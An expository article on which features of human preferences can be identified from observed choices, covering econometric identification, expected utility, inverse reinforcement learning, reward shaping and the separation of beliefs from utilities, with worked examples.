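# Which parts of human preferences can be identified from observed behaviour

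## What it means to identify a preference

Economists, decision theorists and computer scientists all try to work out what people want from what they do. Identification concerns which features of a person's preferences unlimited evidence of this kind would settle, and which it would leave open. Econometricians first met the problem in markets. In 1915, the economist Philip Wright pointed out that what looked like an upward-sloping demand curve for pig iron was really a supply curve, traced out by shifts in demand (Lewbel, *The Identification Zoo*, 2018). More prices and quantities of the same kind would have made the estimate of the supply curve more precise without revealing the demand curve. The same difficulty now arises in value learning, the attempt to infer human values so that AI systems can act on them.

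A traveller has booked a train, and an AI assistant finds a ticket for the same train that costs €20 less and offers to switch her booking. She declines. She may like to make such decisions herself, suspect that the cheaper ticket has a hidden drawback such as a missing seat reservation, or object to the assistant reading through her messages to find it. She may also have misread the offer and thought the new ticket cost more. An observer would see the same offer and refusal in all four cases.

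### Data, models and equivalent explanations

Lewbel's definitions start from the data, meaning everything one could learn from unlimited observations of a given kind. For the traveller, that might be her answer to the assistant at every possible saving. A model is a set of assumptions about how the data arise, including how she behaves and how the records were collected. Two values of the feature one wants to know are observationally equivalent if, under the model, either could produce exactly the same data. The feature is identified if no two different values are observationally equivalent.

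Suppose the traveller accepts an offer whenever the saving exceeds *k* + *c*, where *k* is what she would pay to keep the decision in her own hands and *c* is the loss she expects from faults in the assistant's tickets. After enough offers, we see that she refuses savings below €30 and accepts savings above it. These data identify only the sum, *k* + *c* = 30. She might trust the assistant completely and value making the decision herself at €30, or she might not care who decides but think that one ticket in ten will cost her €300 to put right. Both explanations predict the same choices, however many more offers of this kind she receives.

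If neither quantity can be negative, the data still limit *k* to between 0 and 30. If she might be glad to be rid of the decision, *k* could be negative and the lower limit no longer holds. Econometricians call *k* set-identified because the observations rule out some values and leave a range. Lewbel illustrates this with household budgets. If all we know is that families spend 15 per cent of their money on food on average, and that budget shares are never negative and sum to one, then the average share for clothing lies between 0 and 85 per cent.

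An extra assumption can narrow the range to a single value. If we assume that the traveller trusts the assistant, so that *c* = 0, then *k* is identified as €30, even though we have observed nothing new about her behaviour. Lewbel holds that identification requires a model even in a controlled experiment, so it is useful to ask how much the result depends on each assumption. Some econometricians think that theory seldom justifies enough assumptions to reach a single value, and that ranges should be the normal result. Lewbel also describes a milder practice of finding the assumptions that would give a single value, then dropping the least defensible one to see how much the range widens. Without the assumption of trust, the traveller's *k* could be anywhere between 0 and €30, which is a reason to doubt the single value.

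### What ordinary choices fix

Even when nobody disputes why a person chose, choices among options with certain outcomes identify only a ranking, which economists call ordinal utility, and not how much more she prefers one option to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a person choosing a holiday who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If her preferences are complete (she can compare any two options) and transitive (if she ranks Cardiff at least as high as Bangkok and Bangkok at least as high as Amsterdam, she ranks Cardiff at least as high as Amsterdam), one can give the options numbers so that she always picks the higher. Any numbers in the same order work equally well, so Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff can have utilities 0, 1 and 5, or 0, 4 and 5.

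Choices among guaranteed holidays cannot distinguish the two sets of numbers, but choices involving chance can, because they depend on the distances between the numbers. A coin toss between Amsterdam and Cardiff averages 2.5 on both sets. That is higher than Bangkok's 1 on the first set but lower than its 4 on the second.

Choices among lotteries identify a person's utilities up to the choice of zero and unit. Suppose she prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a gamble that gives her Cardiff with probability 3/4 and Amsterdam otherwise. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. On a scale from 1 to 5, Bangkok gets 4. The second scale is four times the first plus one, and every other scale that fits her choices is also a positive multiple of the first plus a constant. John von Neumann and Oskar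 Morgenstern proved in 1944 that such a scale exists exactly when preferences over lotteries satisfy continuity and independence as well as completeness and transitivity. Continuity requires that for any option between a better and a worse one, some mixture of those two is exactly as good. Independence requires that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change their order.

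Lottery choices identify Bangkok's position on the scale relative to the other two cities, here three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. They do not identify the scale's zero or the size of its unit, and they do not allow comparisons between people. Two people might rank every possible lottery the same way even if one loves Cardiff and the other only dislikes it less than the alternatives. An AI system would need a further assumption to add up their gains.

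The scale also exists only for people who obey the axioms, and many don't. In a well-known case that the economist Maurice Allais devised, people choose between $2,400 for certain and a gamble with a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many take the sure money, which on the expected-utility model means that

0.34 *u*(2,400) > 0.33 *u*(2,500) + 0.01 *u*(0).

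Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble with a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. If the utility of nothing is set to zero, this choice implies that 0.34 times the utility of $2,400 is greater than 0.33 times the utility of $2,500. The same people often prefer a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of $2,400, with nothing otherwise, which implies the reverse. No utility numbers satisfy both inequalities, so these people have no expected-utility scale to identify. An analyst has to change the model, redescribe the outcomes or treat one of the choices as an error.

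Whether a choice can be an error depends on what a preference is. On one reading, common in economics, a preference is a disposition to choose, so the traveller who misread the fare preferred the more expensive ticket. According to the Encyclopedia, most philosophers and decision theorists take preferences to be judgements that explain choices. Only on this second reading can people choose against their own preferences, which makes inferring preferences from people who err a separate problem.

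### Conventions and finite data

Setting Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1 is a normalisation, a convention that picks one of many equivalent scales. By Lewbel's test, a normalisation is harmless if it leaves the quantities one cares about unchanged. In the ticket example the unit is fixed, because *k* is an amount of money, but the zero point can be chosen. One may set the value of keeping the old booking at zero, since a single choice depends only on the difference between the options. The same convention is not harmless when choices follow one another over time. Setting the value at zero every week assumes that keeping the old booking is equally good every week, although the booking may become harder to change as the departure approaches. This is an assumption about her preferences, and it changes the behaviour that the model predicts. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026)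 explains a further ambiguity in sequences of choices. When a model gives each action in each situation a numerical reward, behaviour alone determines those rewards only up to adjustments that depend on the situation.

The discussion so far assumes unlimited data. Estimation means getting close to the right answer with the data one has, and it can fail even where identification succeeds. *Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) gives an example that fits the three holidays. Dividing the correct utilities 0, 3/4 and 1 by 1,000, then adding a constant so that the squares of the three numbers sum to one, gives roughly 0.5768, 0.5775 and 0.5778. This scale still ranks every lottery correctly. So do the scales produced by dividing by a million, then a billion, and so on, but the sequence converges to three equal numbers, which represent a person who is indifferent to everything.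 If an analyst lets the scale drift in this way as data accumulate, the estimates end up meaningless, even with the squares normalised.

For lotteries over money, their remedy is to set the utility of the lowest payment to 0 and of the highest to 1, and to assume that people prefer more money to less. Estimates of utility then converge whenever estimates of the underlying preferences do. For choices between bundles of several goods, they allow for noise, provided that people choose the better bundle more often than the worse by some fixed margin and that utility does not change too abruptly. With four goods, halving the guaranteed upper limit on the error takes 256 times as many choices. More data of the same kind help here, but would not help identify the traveller's *k* and *c*.

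### A notation for what people care about

To keep the explanations of a refusal apart, utility has to depend on more than fares and holidays. Chen and Schonger (2022), in *Social preferences or sacred values?*, write it as *u*(*x*₁, *x*₂, *d*): the payoff of the person who decides, the payoff of somebody else, and the decision itself. Two more arguments, for the procedure and for the holder of the decision, give

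*u*(*x*₁, *x*₂, *r*, *h*, *d*).

Each concern is then a matter of whether utility changes when one argument changes and the others stay fixed.

| Argument | Stands for | Concern, if utility depends on it | For the traveller |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | Own outcome | Ordinary self-interest | The fare and the seat |
| *x*₂ | Others' outcomes | Other-regard, positive or negative | Her usual travel agent loses a commission |
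| *r* | How the outcome comes about | Procedural concern | The assistant read her messages |
| *h* | Who decides | Intrinsic value of the decision right | The assistant picks, not she |
| *d* | The act she chooses | Duty motive | Accepting would break a promise to the agent |

The table adds two explanations to the original four but has no row for distrust or misreading. Distrust concerns the probabilities she attaches to different values of *x*₁. Misreading belongs to the rule that turns her utility into behaviour, which researchers in value learning call the planner. As the table also shows, accepting the offer would have changed all five arguments at once, which is why a single refusal is such weak evidence.

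Chen and Schonger call a preference consequentialist if a utility function of outcomes alone can represent it, and mixed if the function also needs the act itself, *d*. A person moved only by duty ranks acts first and uses outcomes only to break ties. Chen and Schonger treat utility as a description of behaviour, as if people maximised it, and do not claim that it measures happiness. Whether a preference is classed as consequentialist partly depends on what counts as an outcome. Chen and Schonger count reputation and the warm glow of giving as outcomes, and someone who wanted to avoid using *d* could also count a clean conscience.

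### Same past choices, different next step

That freedom to redescribe can make rival theories indistinguishable. Sobel's *Interdependent Preferences and Reciprocity* (2005) compared two schools that economists tend to regard as opposites. George Stigler and Gary Becker, of the Chicago school, modelled households that combine purchases, time and skill into the goods they really want. George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton modelled people who want to act in keeping with a social identity. In both models, utility depends on the outcome and on a further term, which the modeller may specify freely as a function of choices and personal characteristics. Sobel concluded that the models are mathematically identical, because they are "consistent with precisely the same set of observations". Chen and Schonger quote this remark and add that neither model separates a preference for an act from a preference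 for its consequences.

No experiment can decide between theories this general. As Sobel put it, "Rejecting a model is easy, rejecting an approach is nearly impossible." He thought the choice still mattered, because researchers look for different things depending on which theory they use, and the theories make different predictions once their details are specified. His example is Paul, an executive who destroys company files after his boss, Marsha, dismisses him. Paul may be building a reputation as a man nobody should cross, or he may be retaliating for what he sees as an injustice, and the destruction of the files is consistent with both. If he is after future benefits, an older Paul with less career ahead of him should do less damage, and Marsha should change the incentives he faces after he leaves. If he feels wronged, his age should make no difference, and Marsha should look at how the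 company treats people while they still work there.

Likewise, suppose the assistant's maker promises to pay for any fault in a ticket, and the traveller believes the promise. Her expected loss *c* falls to zero. If she refused before only because she distrusted the assistant, she will accept the next offer of a €20 saving, but if she values deciding for herself at €30, she will refuse again. In that case, it would be better for the assistant to find tickets and leave the choice to her. If she objected to the search through her messages, the assistant should search some other way, and if she misread the fare, a clearer screen would be enough. Any of these changes could be compatible with a model that predicted all her past answers.

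Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, warn of the same gap in transport research, where analysts infer drivers' preferences from recorded routes. A reward that reproduces today's traffic may not give a credible forecast for a new toll or a closed road. They also note that a flexible reward can absorb facts unrelated to preference, such as which routes were unavailable. Drivers who never used a bridge because it was shut look the same in the records as drivers who dislike it, and the difference shows only when the bridge opens. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes a related point about AI systems that learn a reward from people's comparisons of options. Such a reward can produce useful behaviour, but it does not measure how well off people are unless a further argument ties it to their preferences.

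## Finding every reward function that fits the same behaviour

People often choose something for what it leads to. Someone may take a dull job because it opens the way to a better one, and an observer who sees only the choice cannot tell how much of the appeal lay in the job and how much in its prospects. To isolate this problem, we assume for now that the chooser plans well and has correct beliefs about where each option leads. A reward function gives a numerical score to each action in each situation, and the chooser maximises the sum of these scores over time. Even under these assumptions and with unlimited data, infinitely many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and a simple formula describes all of them.

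### One model with two histories

Two research traditions infer rewards from sequences of choices. Econometricians use dynamic discrete choice, mostly to predict how people would respond to untried policies. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of Denmark, where taxes on new cars have been high for so long that past data contain little evidence about the effect of a cut. Economists therefore estimated what Danish households want from their cars and simulated other tax rates. Computer scientists use inverse reinforcement learning, mostly to make machines act as people would wish. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, using a reward function with 360 million parameters.

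Both traditions describe a person's situation as a state *s*, which contains everything relevant to her next choice. She takes an action *a*, receives the reward *R*(*s*, *a*) and moves to a new state *s*′, with probabilities that depend on *s* and *a*. A discount factor β, between 0 and 1, measures how much weight she gives to the next period relative to this one. The total worth of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of where it leads:

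*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + β E[*V*(*s*′)].

Here E is the average over possible next states, and *V*(*s*) is the value of being in state *s* if she chooses well from then on.

A perfect planner would take the action with the highest *Q* every time, but people in the same recorded state do different things. In the dynamic discrete choice model that the economist John Rust introduced in 1987, each option also has a momentary appeal that the chooser sees and the observer does not. A headache may make staying at home more attractive one morning. If these shocks are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, which economists favour because it gives simple formulas, she takes action *a* with probability

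π(*a*|*s*) = exp *Q*(*s*, *a*) / Σ exp *Q*(*s*, *b*),

where the sum runs over all the actions *b* open to her. Economists call this rule multinomial logit, and computer scientists call it softmax.

In entropy-regularised inverse reinforcement learning, there are no shocks, and the person chooses the probability π of each action directly. She receives a bonus equal to the entropy of these probabilities, −Σ π log π, which is larger when they are more spread out. She therefore maximises Σ π*Q* − Σ π log π in each state. At the maximum, *Q* − log π must be the same for every action, so π is proportional to exp *Q*, as before. In both models, the value of a state is *V*(*s*) = log Σ exp *Q*(*s*, *b*).

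Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two models imply the same probabilities for every sequence of states and actions when the shocks average zero and the shocks and the bonus have matching scales. No record of behaviour can then distinguish a person with changing moods from one who likes variety for its own sake. Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why people should care about the entropy of their own choices, but which explanation is true makes no difference to recovering rewards.

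### From choice probabilities to rewards

Suppose we have watched someone for long enough to know how often she takes each action in each state, and where each action leads. For two actions *a* and *b* in the same state, the sum in the softmax formula cancels, leaving

log π(*a*|*s*) − log π(*b*|*s*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*(*s*, *b*).

Choice probabilities show only how much better one action is than another in the same state, not how good either action is. This difference is in *Q*, which includes future rewards, so it is not a difference in immediate reward alone.

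To get to rewards, note that log π(*a*|*s*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*). Substituting the definition of *Q* and rearranging gives

*R*(*s*, *a*) = log π(*a*|*s*) + *V*(*s*) − β E[*V*(*s*′)].

We observe the first term on the right, but not the values *V*. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that, whatever number we assign to each state, the formula gives exactly one reward function that produces the observed behaviour and has those numbers as its values. This holds because, with that reward, *Q*(*s*, *a*) equals log π(*a*|*s*) + *V*(*s*), and since the probabilities sum to one, log Σ exp *Q* equals *V*(*s*). With *n* states and *m* actions, there are *nm* rewards to find but only *n*(*m* − 1) independent probabilities to find them from, which leaves *n* free numbers, one for each state.

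Now take two reward functions, *R* and *R*\*, that fit the same behaviour, with values *V* and *V*\*. Subtract one formula from the other, and log π disappears. Writing Φ(*s*) for *V*(*s*) − *V*\*(*s*), we get

*R*\*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + β E[Φ(*s*′)] − Φ(*s*).

This is called potential shaping, after a 1999 result by Andrew Ng and colleagues, and Φ is the potential. When a person moves into a state, that state's potential, discounted by one period, is added to her reward. On the next step the full potential is subtracted, and after discounting the two amounts cancel. Her total reward therefore falls only by the potential of the state she started in, which is the same whatever she does. According to Kang, Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar established in 2002 that this is the only ambiguity in the dynamic discrete choice model for a given discount factor and given transitions. Schlaginhaufen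 and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended the identification results from finite to continuous states and actions.

Noise in people's choices helps identify their rewards. Someone who always took the best action would reveal only which action that was, and a reward of zero for everything would fit her behaviour too, since every action would then be optimal. Noisy choices also show how close the alternatives are in value. The noise sets the unit in which rewards are measured. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) note in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that the scale of the rewards and the amount of noise are not separately identified, since doubling both leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.

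### A worked example: home and work

A consultant with a room near her workplace decides every evening whether to spend the next day at home or at work. Her state is where she is today, and her action is where she decides to be tomorrow. Her discount factor is 0.9 per day. She chooses work on 73 per cent of evenings, whether she spent the day at home or at work.

One reward function that fits her behaviour gives 1 for choosing work and 0 for choosing home. Her choice does not change the rewards available to her tomorrow evening, so future rewards do not favour either option, and the softmax formula gives work a probability of e/(e + 1), or about 0.73.

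If home has a potential of 0 and work a potential of 10, going from home to work adds 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 to the original reward. Staying at work adds 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, going from work to home adds −10, and staying at home adds nothing. The new reward function gives her 10 for going to work, −10 for going home and 0 for staying in either place. If the potentials are instead 0 for home and −1.11 for work, she gets 1.11 for each day she is at work, whatever she decides that evening.

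| Today → tomorrow | Probability | Reward for choosing work | Change from potentials 0 and 10 | Reward for changing place | Reward for being at work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home → work | 0.73 | 1 | +9 | 10 | 0 |
| Home → home | 0.27 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Work → work | 0.73 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1.11 |
| Work → home | 0.27 | 0 | −10 | −10 | 1.11 |

A reward of 10 for going to work does not make her go more often, because it is offset by the lower value of being at work. Under the reward for choosing work, each place has a value of 13.13. Under the reward for changing place, home still has a value of 13.13, but work has a value of only 3.13, since from there she can no longer gain the 10 and loses 10 if she leaves. At home, going to work gives 10 + 0.9 × 3.13 = 12.8 and staying gives 0.9 × 13.13 = 11.8. At work, staying gives 0.9 × 3.13 = 2.8 and leaving gives −10 + 0.9 × 13.13 = 1.8. The difference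 is 1 in both places, as it was before, so she still chooses work on 73 per cent of evenings.

She may choose work because she promised to turn up or because she enjoys being there. These are very different accounts of what she cares about, but they are observationally equivalent if we see only how she spends her evenings.

Some questions have the same answer under every reward function in the set. Van der Laan and colleagues show that choice data identify how much better one plan is than another, as long as the environment stays the same and both plans start from the same place. Suppose the consultant is at home and compares going to work every day with never going. The reward for choosing work gives 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 for the first plan and 0 for the second. The reward for changing place gives 10 on the first day and nothing after that. The reward for being at work gives nothing on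 the first day and 1.11 on every later day, which also comes to 10 after discounting. Shaping adds the same amount to every plan, so it doesn't change the difference between them.

### What a normalisation adds

To pick one reward function from the set, economists usually choose an anchor action in each state and fix its reward, typically at zero. This supplies the missing *n* numbers. For the anchor actions, the formula for rewards becomes a set of equations in which the values *V* are the only unknowns. These equations have one solution, and putting it back into the formula gives every other reward.

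In the example, the inferred reward depends on the anchor, which the analyst chooses before looking at the records. Setting the reward for choosing home to zero in both places produces the reward for choosing work. Setting the reward for staying put to zero, which sounds just as natural, produces the reward for changing place. The same records can therefore give a value of either 1 or 10 for going from home to work.

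Machine learning methods also involve such decisions, sometimes implicitly. Cao and colleagues point out that many maximum-entropy methods in effect assume that the person cares only about the present, which amounts to taking log π as the reward. For the consultant, this gives the reward for choosing work, minus a constant of 1.31. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning can look for a reward that depends on the state alone. If it succeeded here, it would return the reward for being at work. Kang shows that the method is guaranteed to recover the true reward, up to a constant, only if that reward depends on the state alone, the result of each action is certain, the possible moves connect the states closely enough, and training reaches its exact optimum.

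Kang calls the anchor a normalisation, not a restriction, because it does not limit the preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor gives wrong rewards while the model still fits perfectly. These statements are compatible. Every anchor fits the data equally well, but the choice of anchor can change what the model predicts, for example when the value of the traveller's old booking is set at zero every week. Evidence for an anchor therefore has to come from outside the observed behaviour. In Rust's study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor action was replacement, whose payoff was the cost of a new engine. That cost can be checked against a price list, but there is no such source for the reward of a day at home.

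### The discount factor

So far we have assumed that the discount factor, β, is known, but choices alone do not identify it either. The reward for choosing work predicts the consultant's behaviour equally well whether β is 0.9, 0.5 or 0. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) explains that for any choice data and any discount factor, some set of rewards will fit. Researchers usually fix β at a plausible value such as 0.95.

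A better approach is to find something that changes a person's prospects but not her immediate reward. Students who buy a textbook may care about its resale price, but that price does not affect how useful the book is this term. If students buy fewer copies when they expect a lower resale price, the size of the drop shows how much weight they give to the future. Economists call the assumption that current rewards stay the same an exclusion restriction.

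Abbring and Daljord showed that one such restriction is not generally enough to identify β, although many applied researchers had assumed it was. Changing β also changes the values the analyst infers for future states, so the equation for β can have several solutions. Leaving aside values close to one, the restriction narrows β to a finite set, and in some cases, such as deciding when to stop or when to replace something, to a single value. Unlike a normalisation, the restriction can conflict with the data, so it can be tested. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) applies exclusion restrictions to people who give extra weight to the present.

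These results also depend on knowing the distribution of the shocks. Abbring and Daljord report an earlier finding that every discount factor from 0 up to 1 is compatible with the data if one assumes almost nothing about that distribution.

### Watching the same rewards under different conditions

Changing what the person's actions lead to, or how much the future matters to her, can provide further evidence. Cao and colleagues proved that two sets of observations are enough to identify the reward up to a constant, if the reward is the same in both and the transitions or discount factors differ in the right way. The constant remains unknown because adding the same number to every reward never changes a choice.

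The consultant example shows why this works. Suppose we could observe her, or someone with the same rewards, giving no weight to the future. Or suppose her discount factor stays at 0.9, but a fault on the line makes half her trips to work fail, leaving her at home for the day, while trips home run normally. In either case, the three reward functions, which previously predicted the same behaviour, would predict different behaviour.

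| Reward function | Chooses work if the future has no weight | Chooses work from home, with the rail fault | Chooses work again when there, with the rail fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| For choosing work | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| For changing place | Over 99.9% | 98% | 9% |
| For being at work | 50% | 68% | 82% |

The reward for changing place leads to the strangest predictions. It gives her 10 for setting out, even if the trip fails. She would therefore keep setting out and, whenever she arrived, would usually give up 10 to go home and start again.

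Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the theorem into a checkable condition. "Experts" here are the people under observation, who may be different people or one person at different times. The rewards implied by two experts' behaviour must be equal, which gives one equation for every combination of state and action. The unknowns are the values of each state to each of the two experts. The reward is identified up to a constant exactly when the number of independent equations is one less than the number of unknowns. For the consultant before and during the rail fault, there are four unknowns and three of the four equations are independent, so the condition holds. If the second period had been another month of ordinary service, only two equations would have been independent and the condition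 would have failed.

The condition is simpler if the experts differ only in their discount factor. The actions must differ enough in where they lead that the only way to make them all equally good on average is to give every state the same score. When the condition only just holds, small errors in the estimated probabilities can cause large errors in the rewards.

The theorem holds only if the same reward lies behind both sets of observations. This is a strong assumption for two people, though we can sometimes tell it is false because no common reward fits the data. It can also fail for one person, and that failure can be easy to miss. The analysis attaches rewards to a state and an action, so the consultant gets her extra 9 for setting out. If she gets it for arriving instead, a failed trip earns no extra, the loan works exactly as before, and she chooses work on 73 per cent of evenings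 during the fault too. Ng and colleagues proved that this kind of shaping does not change optimal behaviour in any environment, as long as the discount factor stays the same. Observing more rail faults would therefore not reveal the shaping, but observing her with a different discount factor could.

A deadline can provide some of the information that a second environment would. Cao and colleagues showed that one person's choices over a fixed number of periods can identify her reward up to a constant, because the future matters less as the end approaches. Her rewards must stay the same over time, the analyst must know what the final state is worth to her, and her actions must be able to take her through the states in varied enough ways. Someone who has to alternate between two sites fails the last requirement, so her choices would stay the same if every reward at one site rose by some amount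 and every reward at the other fell by slightly more to make up for discounting.

### Choosing what to observe, and assuming simpler rewards

Recent work examines which environments are worth observing. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two grid worlds with the same reward features but different layouts. Unlimited feedback in the first layout gives a reward that works in both, but unlimited feedback in the second leaves an ambiguity that can cause failures in the first. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets the learner choose the transition dynamics under which it observes the expert, with guarantees on how many demonstrations it needs. These guarantees assume that the experimenter can change the expert's environment, which is easier for a simulated robot than for a person at work.

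Other people are part of the environment as well. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies a leader who commits to a policy and a follower who responds to it, such as rangers who choose patrols and poachers who choose where to hunt. While the patrol pattern stays fixed, the poachers' choices show only how their options compare on average against that pattern. Two sets of motives can produce the same averages but very different responses to a new pattern, so watching the same pattern for longer does not tell them apart. The paper's method varies the patrols to draw out informative responses. It is designed to learn only a reward good enough for choosing patrols, and the remaining loss shrinks with the square root of the number of interactions. It assumes that the follower knows the leader's policy, follows the softmax rule, and has a reward that is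 a weighted sum of known features.

Assuming that the reward is simple can also shrink the set without new observations. Rolland and colleagues show that identification becomes easier when the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) covers a harder case, in which rewards may change from one period to the next. It assumes either that the rewards seldom change (sparsity) or that a few features, not known in advance, account for the rewards in every period. Under the sparsity assumption, the algorithm works backwards from the last period, keeping the reward constant for as long as that fits the behaviour, and so finds a history with the fewest possible changes.

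Both assumptions can be reasonable for a task with a few distinct stages. But if someone's tastes drift from day to day, the sparsity method will still return the steadiest history of tastes that fits her choices. Like an anchor action, it selects among the rewards that fit, so justifying it requires independent reasons to think her tastes are stable.

### Concerns about states and concerns about actions

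Whether behaviour can reveal a concern depends partly on whether the concern attaches to a state or to an action. Suppose someone values living under a fair institution at 5 points a day, and nothing she does affects whether the institution is fair. If it stays fair for good, this adds 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 to the value of every option she faces, so she chooses exactly as she would if she did not care about fairness. If the institution changes for reasons outside her control, the amount varies over time, but at any moment it is still the same for all her options. Rolland and colleagues prove more generally that when part of the state evolves on its own, unaffected by the person's actions or by the rest of the state, no number of experts is enough to identify the full reward function, even up to a constant.

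The concern can show in her behaviour if she can influence the institution, for example by voting, or move to a place with a fairer one. Even then, her choices in one environment cannot separate the value she places on living under a fair institution from the value she places on choosing it, just as the consultant's evenings could not separate being at work from choosing work. If her actions differ enough in where they lead, an analyst who assumes that only states matter can recover how much better one state is than another, but that assumption rules out in advance the possibility that she values the act of choosing.

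A concern is easier to recover if it distinguishes between actions available in the same state, especially if those actions lead to the same future. Suppose an employee can send a leave request to an impartial panel or to a manager who decides on a whim, and that both approve requests equally often and leave her in the same position afterwards. Potential shaping adds the same amount to both actions, so it cancels when they are compared. The logarithm of the ratio between the two choice probabilities is then the difference in reward, measured in units of the noise, and calculating it doesn't require an anchor, a second environment or a known discount factor. This depends on the two routes leading to the same states. If a refusal by the manager leaves her resentful for weeks, that resentment is part of the state she ends up in.

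## Separating preferences from beliefs and mistakes

The consultant in the last example planned well and knew where each action would lead. When people hold false beliefs or plan badly, their choices depend on those errors as well as on what they want. An analyst who guesses wrongly about someone's beliefs or planning will misjudge that person's preferences, however much behaviour the analyst observes.

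### Probability times utility

Ada and Bea take the same train, and each can buy insurance that pays out if the operator cancels it. Ada thinks the chance of a cancellation is one in two, and being stranded would double the value of an extra euro to her. Bea thinks the chance is only one in four, but she has no savings, so being stranded would make an extra euro worth six times as much to her.

| | Ada | Bea |
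|---|---|---|
| Probability of a cancellation | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Value of an extra euro after a cancellation | 2 | 4 |
| Probability times value | 1 | 1 |
| Probability that the train runs | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Value of an extra euro if the train runs | 1 | 2/3 |
| Probability times value | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Someone who maximises expected utility weighs a payment in each case by the probability of that case times the value of money in it. The two women have the same product for a cancellation, since 0.5 × 2 = 0.25 × 4, and the same product if the train runs. Each would give up as much as €2 if the train runs to get €1 if it doesn't, so we could not tell them apart by their choices about cover.

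Economists call utility state-dependent when the value of a payment depends on how events turn out. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, sets out the ambiguity in general form. Let μ(*s*) be the probability a person gives to a state of the world *s*, and *u*ₛ the utility of what she would receive in it. Now take any other probabilities μ̃(*s*), none of them zero, and multiply each utility by μ(*s*)/μ̃(*s*). Her expected utility stays the same:

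Σ μ̃(*s*) · [μ(*s*)/μ̃(*s*)] · *u*ₛ = Σ μ(*s*) · *u*ₛ.

Any beliefs that give every state some chance will therefore fit her choices if the analyst adjusts the utilities to match. The holiday lotteries avoided this problem because the person knew the odds, and Cardiff was equally good whatever the result of the draw.

Tsakas points out that the ambiguity does no harm if we only want to predict more choices of the same kind. It matters once beliefs change. Suppose the railway publishes a reliable forecast of a 10 per cent chance of cancellation, and €1 of cover costs 50 cents, which the buyer pays only if the train runs. Ada's expected gain from the cover is now 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 and her expected loss is 0.9 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.45, so she stops buying it. Bea's expected gain is 0.4 and her expected loss is 0.3, so she keeps buying it. Their earlier purchases did not show that Ada needed the forecast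 while Bea needed the cover.

The usual solution is to assume that money is worth the same in every state, which leaves only one set of probabilities that fits. Like the anchor actions in the last section, this assumption picks one of the explanations that fit the data equally well. Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory derives probabilities from bets, told Robert Aumann in a letter that the problem was serious, but "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along." According to Tsakas, some theories that depart from expected utility avoid the problem, but others don't.

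### Generous offers in the ultimatum game

A person's beliefs can also lead her to act generously for selfish reasons. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to divide a sum of money with a responder, and both get nothing if the responder rejects the offer. Proposers often offer half, which many experimental economists have taken as evidence that people care about fairness. But a proposer who cares only about her own payoff might also offer half if she expects the responder to reject anything less.

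Manski (2004) shows in *Measuring Expectations* how easily this happens. His proposers maximise either their own payoff or the product of the two players' payoffs, which gives both players equal weight. They also hold one of three beliefs about how the chance of acceptance rises with the offer. If the sum is $12, the best offers are as follows.

| The proposer maximises | Chance rises from 50% at $0 to 100% at $6 | Chance rises from 0% at $0 to 100% at $6 | Chance rises from 0% at $0 to 100% at $12 |
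|---|---|---|---|
| Her own payoff | $3 | $6 | $6 |
| The product of both payoffs | $6 | $6 | $8 |

In the middle column, the proposer thinks that an offer of *c* dollars, up to $6, has a *c*/(12 − *c*) chance of being accepted. If she offers $4, she expects a 50 per cent chance of keeping $8, which is worth $4 on average. Her expected payoff equals her offer up to $6, so a selfish proposer offers half. Four of the six types do the same. An offer of $3 or $8 would reveal the proposer's type, but only because the model allows no other motives or beliefs.

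If we could learn what proposers believe, we would know which column each one belongs in. In this model, a proposer who expects responders to accept low offers fairly often, as in the left-hand column, and still offers $6 must care about the responder's payoff. But in the middle column both kinds of proposer offer $6, so we couldn't tell their motives apart even if we knew their beliefs. To do that, we would have to change the game or what they expect.

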